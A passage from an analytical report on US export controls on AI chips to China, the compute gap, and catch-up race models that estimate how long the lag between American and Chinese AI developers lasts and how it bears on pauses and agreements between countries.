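The latest rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, covers rented chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. If that period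 starts on 19 November, the effective date given in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, it ends in mid-February 2027, so no model released in 2026 can show the rule's full effect.

### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Compute spending covers experiments and answering customers' requests as well as training, so a company with many customers can spend ten times as much without training a model that is ten times larger. MiniMax and Zhipu may also have less compute than Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business.

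Estimates for single models vary more. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. By these estimates, GPT-5 took about 4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI labels the estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China.

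Deliveries of chips give a smaller ratio. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, while China received less than 10 percent. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch AI could trace the chips through customs records because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip had at most about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. China's share excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as in Malaysia, because the estimate counts chips by where they were delivered.

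### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

To turn any of these ratios into a lag, a modeller needs to know how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower uses equally good algorithms but has R times less compute. The leader had the follower's present effective compute at the time when its own was R times smaller than today. Since it grows by g each year, this was τ years ago, where g^τ = R. Taking logarithms gives

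lag in years = ln R / ln g

Suppose R is 10, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Then g is 5 × 3 = 15, and the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, g is 30 and the lag is about 8 months.

These growth factors are round numbers for illustration, and efficiency is the harder of the two to measure. Researchers usually measure how quickly the compute needed to match an old result falls, which is sometimes called catch-up efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a gain of 2.5 times a year. It also cites a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its price two years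 earlier. That is a gain of 3.2 times a year, but part of it came from cheaper chips. Training compute for the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010 on, or fourfold a year. Fourfold growth in compute and 2.5-fold growth in efficiency make g equal to 10, so a tenfold compute gap would be a lag of one year.

The table applies the formula to the compute ratios above.

| Comparison | R | Lag in months if g = 15 | Lag in months if g = 30 |
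|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| New computing power, United States and China, 2022 to mid-2026 | at least 7.2 | at least 8.7 | at least 7.0 |
| Compute spending in 2025, Anthropic and MiniMax plus Zhipu | over 10 | over 10.2 | over 8.1 |
| Training compute, United States and China (IFP) | 16 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

The lag depends only weakly on the ratio R. If g is 15, doubling R from 10 to 20 adds about three months, so a large error in the compute estimate causes a fairly small error in the lag. For the same reason, a control has to change R a lot to change the lag noticeably.

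Most measured lags between American and Chinese models are between four and eight months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), those lags correspond to a ratio in effective compute of 2.5 to 6. If the true gap in training compute is tenfold, Chinese developers must be making up the remaining factor of 1.6 to 4 in some other way. With g at 30, the remaining factor is about 3 for a four-month lag and almost 1, meaning no gap, for an eight-month lag.

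Distillation could account for that factor, since Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. IFP favours this explanation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that a 16-fold gap implies a lag of about 13 months without distillation, compared with a measured lag of about 6.5 months. A 13-month lag corresponds to a g of about 13.

The other 6.5 months may partly reflect distillation, but they also include every error in R, g and the measured lag. Setting g to 30 and keeping everything else the same reduces the remainder to 3.3 months. Chinese companies might also devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs, use uncounted chips, copy published methods or train for the benchmarks. All of these would shorten the measured lag, and one equation cannot separate their effects from each other or from distillation.

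The assumption of equally good algorithms looks doubtful too. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scores 141.6 and DeepSeek's improved R1 (May 2025) scores 141.8, but DeepSeek used about an eighth of the compute. If every developer had the same algorithms and these became three times as efficient each year, an eightfold saving would take 23 months, but the improved R1 came only three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's methods may have been unusually efficient, or it may have learned from stronger models' outputs, which don't count towards its own training compute.

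American models' scores don't follow compute closely either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. At best, the formula gives the expected lag between two developers that use compute equally well.

### Better algorithms help both sides

Chips can still matter even when DeepSeek matches an older American model with much less compute. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect lets a follower reach an old capability with a smaller budget, and the performance effect lets the leader reach a new capability with the budget it already has.

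For example, suppose a capability takes 100 units of compute today. The leader has 100 units, the follower has 10, and neither budget changes. If efficiency triples every year, the follower can reach the capability after about 25 months, because 10 units will then do the work of 100. By then the leader's 100 units will do the work of 1,000, so the leader will still have ten times as much effective compute.

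Faster progress in algorithms therefore shortens the lag in months without reducing the compute gap. If efficiency grew sixfold a year in this example, the follower would need 15 months instead of 25. A modeller who sees the lag shrink should check whether the follower gained compute or the whole field sped up.

The example uses the three simplifying assumptions in the basic model by Pilz and colleagues: budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing the first two usually favours the leader, which can raise its budget faster and keep its methods secret. Relaxing the third favours followers, which can download open-weight models or pay for access to closed ones.

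A performance ceiling also helps followers catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute gives a leader almost no advantage at that task. The same may be true of competition mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5. Compute controls should matter least for tasks where performance is close to its ceiling.

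### Chips that reach Chinese developers anyway

A control can widen the lag only as far as it reduces the compute Chinese developers use, and they have several ways around it. Chips that a company bought before a rule took effect keep working for years. Others are smuggled in. US agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

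Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the controls restricted the best Chinese developers much less than national chip counts imply.

Renting chips abroad is often legal and is easier to count than smuggling. IFP estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s in 2026, of which about 1 million is rented abroad. It expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. These figures include smuggled chips, which are hard to estimate.

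They also allow a rough estimate of what the November 2026 rule could achieve. If the rule eliminated all 2.8 million rented H100 equivalents and nothing replaced them, China would have 6.0 million instead of 8.8 million at the end of 2027. Its compute would fall by a factor of 1.47, and the lag would grow by ln 1.47 / ln 15 years, or 1.7 months. The effect would be larger for a company that depends heavily on rented chips. One that rented half its compute and lost that half would fall about three months further behind.

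The rule will probably achieve less than that, since it allows rentals below the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is more than half the compute DeepSeek needed for R1, but less than 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A Chinese company could therefore still use rented chips to train, over several months, a model that would have been fairly strong in early 2025, but not one near the frontier.

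China's remaining source of compute is its own chips. ServerNews reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year. The main obstacle to making more is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even so, IFP expects American-designed chips to supply only about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027. The other 35 percent would equal about 3.1 million H100s, slightly more than the compute China is expected to rent.

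### Looking for the controls in the lag

If the controls work, the lag should grow after each new rule, other things equal. With g at 15, if China's training compute stopped growing while America's grew fivefold a year, the lag would increase by seven months a year, which would be easy to see. But if a rule only slowed China's growth from fivefold to fourfold a year, the lag would increase by one month a year, well within the four months of uncertainty in Kimi K3's score.

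The effect also takes time to appear. Suppose Chinese companies own 100 units of compute and plan to buy another 100 this year, but a new rule halves their purchases. They will end the year with 150 units instead of 200, which corresponds to only 1.3 months of lag. They must then plan and finish a training run, which might take three months, before the shortage can affect a benchmark score. By then, BIS may have changed the rules again.

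Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries can't be used to test the October 2022 rule, because the series begins in 2023, after the rule took effect. It does cover the tighter rule of November 2023. The lag was growing because no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight months before the tighter rule. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, six months after that rule, and fell soon afterwards while the rule was still in force, so the timing of the peak doesn't show that the rule widened the lag.

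The effect of later rule changes on the lag is no clearer. By December 2025, a year after the revised rules on chips and equipment, the lag was about eight months, close to the long-run average of seven. After BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. A looser rule would be expected to shorten the lag, but five months is very little time to get a licence, install the chips and train a model. CAISI also used different tests for the two models.

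American companies were also building data centres quickly, and would have increased their share of new computing power even if no rule had changed. Epoch AI estimates that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. If China's share had stayed at 10 percent throughout, the rise in the American share from 62 to 78 percent would add only one month to the lag. The lag could therefore stay stable while the compute gap widened modestly.

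The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe a China that faced none, and no other country resembles it closely enough to stand in for it. France is a partial comparison, because French companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. In Epoch AI's data, the French company Mistral's best model of May 2025 scored 134.9, while DeepSeek's improved R1, released the same month, scored 141.8. Access to chips therefore isn't enough to keep up. But Mistral differs from DeepSeek in money, staff and strategy, so the comparison doesn't show how well DeepSeek would have done with better chips.

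### Do controls preserve the lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can argue that the stable lag is evidence that the controls work. Chinese companies have talented researchers, publish strong methods and learn from American models, yet they have not taken the lead. Without controls, they could also have had more and better chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production made the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening.

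Opponents of chip controls expect Chinese companies to replace the chips they cannot buy. President Trump favoured selling China only older chips, but he made this argument in November 2026, saying that if the United States refuses to sell, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A ban sends customers to Huawei who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their money can pay for better factories and designs. Huawei has announced that its Ascend 960DT chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

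Better algorithms are another possible substitute for chips. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute pushes developers to look for methods that use less of it. But American companies can also use any published method, and they have more chips to run it on.

The two views can both be right over different periods. Huawei's output is still too small compared with Nvidia's for domestic chips to have replaced most of the missing American ones by 2026, so for now the controls probably keep the compute gap wider than it would otherwise be. The case for substitution concerns later years and depends on how fast Chinese chip production would have grown without the controls. China would have had strong reasons to build its own chip industry anyway, so even rapid growth at Huawei would not prove that the controls caused it.

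US policy on chip sales to China could also change. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China behind in hardware but reduce Huawei's captive market. Forecasts beyond 2028 should therefore include a wide range of growth rates for China's compute.

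### The copies that benchmarks do not count

Even a perfect measurement of the lag would miss part of the effect of chips. Chips limit how many copies of a model a developer can run, and benchmark scores don't measure that. Two countries could have equally good models, but the one with more chips could get much more work out of them.

The controls may affect how many copies of a model a country can run more than they affect training. Epoch AI compares chips by how many requests they can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long text in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, equals an estimated eight H200s on this measure, although its advantage in peak computing speed is much smaller. The true ratio may be different, since a GB300 reached only about half the calculated capacity in a test with Kimi K3.

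Worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the capacity for running agents but only half of the peak computing power. The January 2026 rule lets Chinese companies apply for H200s but not for Blackwell chips, so licensed imports would help them more in training a model than in running many copies of it.

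In a race model, the number of AI copies matters most if they do research. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader with more compute could run more automated researchers, which would improve its algorithms and chips. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. The effect would appear in benchmark lags only after the automated researchers helped produce a better model, so a lag measured today could seriously understate the leader's advantage.

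## Putting the measured gaps into a simple race model

We can't tell from a follower's scores how much of its progress comes from diffusion. Putting a measured gap into the catch-up equation shows how much this unknown share matters when the leader stops or a government restricts chips.

### Where the gap settles

Let the leader's score rise by g points a year, and let G be the gap between leader and follower. The follower gains a points a year from its own work and δG from diffusion, so the gap changes at the rate

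dG/dt = g − a − δG

The gap stops changing when diffusion exactly makes up the difference in the two sides' own growth. This resting gap is

G* = (g − a) / δ

A gap that starts at G₀ moves towards it along the path

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) e^(−δt)

Gan derives the same solution for a leader that advances at a constant speed. Any excess over the resting gap halves every 0.69/δ years.

We can therefore infer only the ratio of g − a to δ from a steady gap. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points in early 2026. If the leader grows by 15 points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's latest estimate, any follower with a = 15 − 8δ stays 8 points behind. With slow diffusion (δ = 0.5), the follower might gain 11 points a year by itself and 4 from diffusion. With fast diffusion (δ = 1.5), it might gain 3 by itself and 12 from diffusion. These values of a and δ are illustrative,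 and nobody has estimated either pair from data.

### Stopping, cutting off diffusion and restricting chips

The table shows what happens to each follower under three changes, each made separately.

| | Slow diffusion (a = 11, δ = 0.5) | Fast diffusion (a = 3, δ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops: time until the follower draws level | 7.4 months | 12.9 months |
| Diffusion ends: gap after one year | 12 points | 20 points |
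| Controls lower own growth by 2 points a year: gap after one year | 9.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Controls lower own growth by 2 points a year: long-run gap | 12 points | 9.3 points |

When the leader stops, g falls to zero and the gap closes after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ years. For a gap that was steady beforehand, this equals

G × ln(g/a) / (g − a)

The backward-looking lag is 6.4 months under both settings. This is the shortest possible estimate, and it is correct only if the follower gets nothing from diffusion. The estimate has no upper limit, because a follower with almost no growth of its own would take almost forever to cover the last few points.

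Measuring the gap more precisely would not remove the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how fast capabilities diffuse. With the follower's own growth held fixed, Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 points gives 6.5 to 10.2 months under slow diffusion and 11.3 to 17.7 months under fast diffusion, two ranges that do not overlap.

If diffusion stops completely, the gap grows by g − a every year without limit. This is an extreme case, because a leader can protect its methods and restrict access to its models but can't stop rivals from learning that something works.

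Restricting chips has the opposite pattern. The follower that relies on its own research ends up further behind, because weak diffusion does little to make up for the lost growth, but it takes years to fall that far back. After one year the two followers differ by only half a point, and the controls have widened the gap by less than 2 points in both cases. The first-year widening would be that small for any value of δ, so a year of data after a new chip rule would be almost no help in estimating how fast capabilities spread.

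Equal percentage cuts allow a fairer comparison of the two kinds of policy. If the leader then stops, cutting the follower's own growth by 10 percent today, before the gap has had time to change, delays catch-up by about 0.7 months, whether diffusion is slow or fast. Cutting δ by 10 percent also adds 0.7 months under fast diffusion, but only 0.1 under slow diffusion. Chip controls are therefore the safer choice for a government that does not know δ, at least if both cuts are equally hard to achieve. In Gan's fuller model, where AI speeds up research, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3.

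### Telling slow diffusion from fast

Slow and fast diffusion differ in how quickly an unusually large gap shrinks. Suppose the leader releases a model 6 points above its trend, which widens the gap from 8 points to 14, and then keeps improving by 15 points a year. Six months later, the gap is 12.7 points under slow diffusion and 10.8 under fast diffusion. After a year, it is 11.6 and 9.3, respectively. The two results never differ by more than 2.3 points, less than the uncertainty of about ±2.5 points in Kimi K3's score alone.

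Averaging over many jumps would reduce the noise, but there have not been many. In Epoch AI's September data, only two of the 17 changes in the top model since GPT-4 raised the frontier by more than 3.2 points. o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points and o1 by 6.0. OpenAI released both in the last four months of 2024.

DeepSeek's response to those two jumps shows that a single episode can give a badly misleading estimate of δ. DeepSeek's V3 was 9.6 points behind o1 on 26 December 2024, and R1 was only 3.0 points behind 25 days later. If gradual diffusion alone had narrowed the gap, δ would be about 17 per year. In fact, R1 added months of DeepSeek's own work to the index in one day.

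Estimates of δ from more ordinary months are also unstable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the best open-weight score was Kimi K2.6's 151.0. Kimi K3 raised it to 157.3 on 16 July. If followers were gaining 11 points a year on their own, that rise implies a δ of about 2.1. But K3 was still the best open-weight model on 1 September, and ending the calculation on that date lowers δ to 0.8. Ending in July but using the bottom of K3's 90 percent interval gives 0.6.

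Errors in the scores also make diffusion look faster than it is. If bad luck in testing makes the gap look 2 points too wide today, the next measurement will on average show it 2 points narrower, even if the true gap hasn't changed. Similarly, a gap that looks too narrow will on average seem to widen. An analyst will mistake both movements for a return to the resting gap.

Under slow diffusion, 78 percent of an unusual gap remains after six months. Because of this bias, an analyst comparing two measurements taken six months apart will see only 39 percent remain if the errors are independent and vary as much as the true gap does. That corresponds to a δ of 1.9, so slow diffusion would look faster than the fast setting.

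A short record has the same effect even if every score is exact. Only seven half-years have passed since GPT-4, and the resting gap has to be estimated from those same seven points. The points tend to lie closer to their own average than to the true resting gap, so the gap seems to return to rest faster than it really does. By a standard approximation, this bias would lower the 78 percent to about 30 percent and raise the estimated δ from 0.5 to 2.4. The approximation is rough for so few points, but the direction of the bias is well established. An uncorrected estimate of δ from the public record is therefore likely to be too high.

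### How much safety a lead buys

In the race model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams.

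Suppose the leader has a capability advantage Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can draw level by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, and winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to cut its precautions further once these are equal, which happens at

s = Δ / e

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can afford full safety.

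A measured lag has to be converted before it can be used as Δ in this model. A Δ of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, and nobody knows how many months that is. Suppose it is 12 months, the conversion is proportional, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. A lead of 3 months then means a 75 percent chance of disaster, 6 months means 50 percent, and 12 months means none. If dropping all precautions would save 24 months, the figures are 88, 75 and 50 percent. Whatever the true number of months, lengthening the lead within the range from 3 to 12 months lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, but without knowing that number, the level of risk could be almost anything.

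The choice of rival matters even more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's runner-up was OpenAI, not a Chinese company. If dropping all precautions is worth twelve months, Claude Fable 5's lead of 0.77 points, or about 20 days, allows a safety level of about 5 percent. The lag between the United States and China would affect the result only if the American companies acted as one team. A lag of six to eight months would then lower the chance of disaster to between 50 and 33 percent.

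Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the risk. A close runner-up makes the leader take risks only if the leader knows how close it is. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

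Public capability indexes move developers towards the last case, in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The result is the same for lags of 3 and 12 months because it does not use a measured lag, but it does depend on enmity. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both small, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

### Time that a leader can spend

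*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. Some measured leads fall within this range, such as the seven months in which no rival matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. The 20-day gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is much shorter.

The scenario's range is also wide enough that a leader like OpenBrain could keep its lead through a six-month pause for safety work at one end of the range but not at the other. Suppose its rivals resemble the two illustrative followers. If they start 3 months behind, they catch up after 3.5 months under slow diffusion and 6 months under fast diffusion, so the lead is gone by the end of the pause. If they start 9 months behind, they need 10.5 months under slow diffusion and 18 under fast, so the leader is still ahead when the pause ends.

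The group's later updates mainly concern when AI will reach certain milestones. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work. They saw a serious weakness in their earlier reliance on the length of tasks that AI can complete, because it is unclear what length corresponds to the Automated Coder.

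Today's gap is more useful for predicting who will be ahead at the date that matters if that date is sooner. Suppose that in autumn 2026 a follower is further behind than the resting gap. Under slow diffusion, 42 percent of the excess would remain in mid-2028 and 21 percent in late 2029. Under fast diffusion, 7 percent would remain in mid-2028 and about 1 percent in late 2029. A forecaster who believes that diffusion is fast should therefore give little weight to who is ahead now and focus on the resting gap.

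The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. It defines pacing as influencing when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. For this policy, Gan uses the catch-up equation to prove that a leader advancing at least as fast as the follower's own growth never loses its lead, while a slower leader loses it if both continue for long enough.

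The follower eventually overtakes the leader if the leader's growth falls below a threshold, which is 11 points a year under slow diffusion and 3 under fast. If the leader slowed from 15 points a year to 8, the slow-diffusion follower would overtake it after 20 months. The fast-diffusion follower would never overtake it, and the gap would settle at 3.3 points. The threshold is the same whatever the gap, whether the follower is 3 months behind or 12. A government that wants to know how far it can slow its own companies needs an estimate of its rival's own growth, which published lags do not provide.

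### An agreement that runs out

Gan's model also covers an agreement in which two countries pause together but either could secretly continue. Monitoring produces a certain number of findings per month, and a country that learns of a secret advance in time restarts its own programme. The shorter the follower's catch-up time, the more monitoring is needed to make cheating unattractive. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement, so with Gan's illustrative payoffs and costs, the agreement is possible only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

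The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even though both sides keep their promises. Installed compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. In the baseline, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The agreement therefore stops being possible after 18.9 months.

Gan calibrates the model to a six-month lag, which measurements can support. How long the agreement lasts also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The table shows Gan's results for followers that are all six months behind and initially advance at the same speed.

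| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| none | 6.0 months | never possible |

Diffusion accounts for 80 percent of the progress in the fast setting and 27 percent in the slow one. A steady gap fits both equally well, so we can't determine from it whether an agreement would last a year and a half or barely start.

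Gan's conclusion that a voluntary agreement can start at all also depends on the lag, and it does not hold across the whole range from 3 to 12 months. In the version of the model without acceleration, a follower 3 months behind needs 3.5 months to catch up under slow diffusion and 6 under fast, so no agreement is possible in either case. A follower 6 months behind needs just under 7 months under slow diffusion, which passes the test by a few days, and 12 under fast. A follower 12 months behind needs 14 months under slow diffusion and 24 under fast, so an agreement can begin in both cases.

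The follower's compute could also change the answer. Gan calculates that, without any diffusion, an agreement can start only if a follower with as much compute as the leader is at least 11.6 months behind. This minimum falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. National estimates of the compute gap could be used here, but the relevant figure is the compute a country would have for a secret programme, which is smaller than its total and harder to observe.

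Gan's calibration fixes the catch-up time at 12 months, so changing the lag also changes diffusion's share of the follower's progress. Without acceleration, that share is 98 percent at a lag of 3 months and zero at 12 months.

The finding that the response time shrinks is more robust, since it holds in every case Gan tries where the countries start with any time to respond. But the date when the agreement fails also depends on costs that nobody has measured. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

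### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains why hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep an agreement to slow down. Rivals see a new capability only after a deployment lag, and a longer lag lets a company that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before anyone responds.

Release dates give a rough estimate of this hidden lead. At 15 points a year, the 42 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement amount to 1.7 points, and the 105 days until Fable 5's public release amount to 4.3. For a country 8 points ahead, this adds a fifth to a half to the visible lead. For two companies 0.77 points apart, the hidden lead would be several times larger than the visible one.

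A hidden lead endangers an agreement most when rivals are close, because their public scores are then the least reliable guide to which of them is ahead. The danger does not depend on whether followers are 3 or 12 months behind.

### When months and points stop measuring advantage

All these calculations treat a point or a month of lead as equally valuable whenever it occurs. That assumption may be wrong if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's model, capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, but the second half of that range takes only the last 3.

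A follower six months behind when the stretch begins trails by 0.06 on this scale. If it is still six months behind when the leader finishes, it trails by 0.71, according to Gan's formulas. A follower three months behind would trail by 0.51 at the end, and one twelve months behind by 0.90. Across the whole range of measured lags, the gap on this scale can therefore grow a great deal while the lag in months stays the same. However, the speed of the last stretch is a forecast that today's benchmark scores cannot confirm. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the same stretch, as Gan reports them, run from 9 to 18 months, with a substantial chance that it takes many years.

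A leader can also lose the top score and still win the race. Gan describes a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits. The follower passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Being overtaken would be a disaster for the leader only if the follower could do something decisive during its temporary lead, and benchmarks can't show whether such an action exists.

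*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the American research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in advanced AI becomes lasting economic dominance. RAND simulated competitors under a wide range of assumptions. The two main outcomes were that diffusion and the cost of adjusting investment erode early leads, or that feedback passes a critical threshold and the competitors diverge. Divergence does not require AI that improves itself, because a leader can also learn from customer data or spend its profits on infrastructure that its rivals cannot match.

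Adding a feedback term to the catch-up equation gives a similar threshold. Suppose feedback raises the leader's growth by 0.75 points a year for every extra point of lead, and a lucky release puts the leader 2 points further ahead than usual. Under fast diffusion, δ is 1.5, which exceeds the feedback, so the extra 2 points shrink to 0.2 after three years. Under slow diffusion, δ is only 0.5, so they grow to 4.2 over the same period and keep growing. The rate at which a gap shrinks after a jump measures only the difference between δ and the feedback, so a measurement made before the feedback becomes strong could not rule out divergence later.
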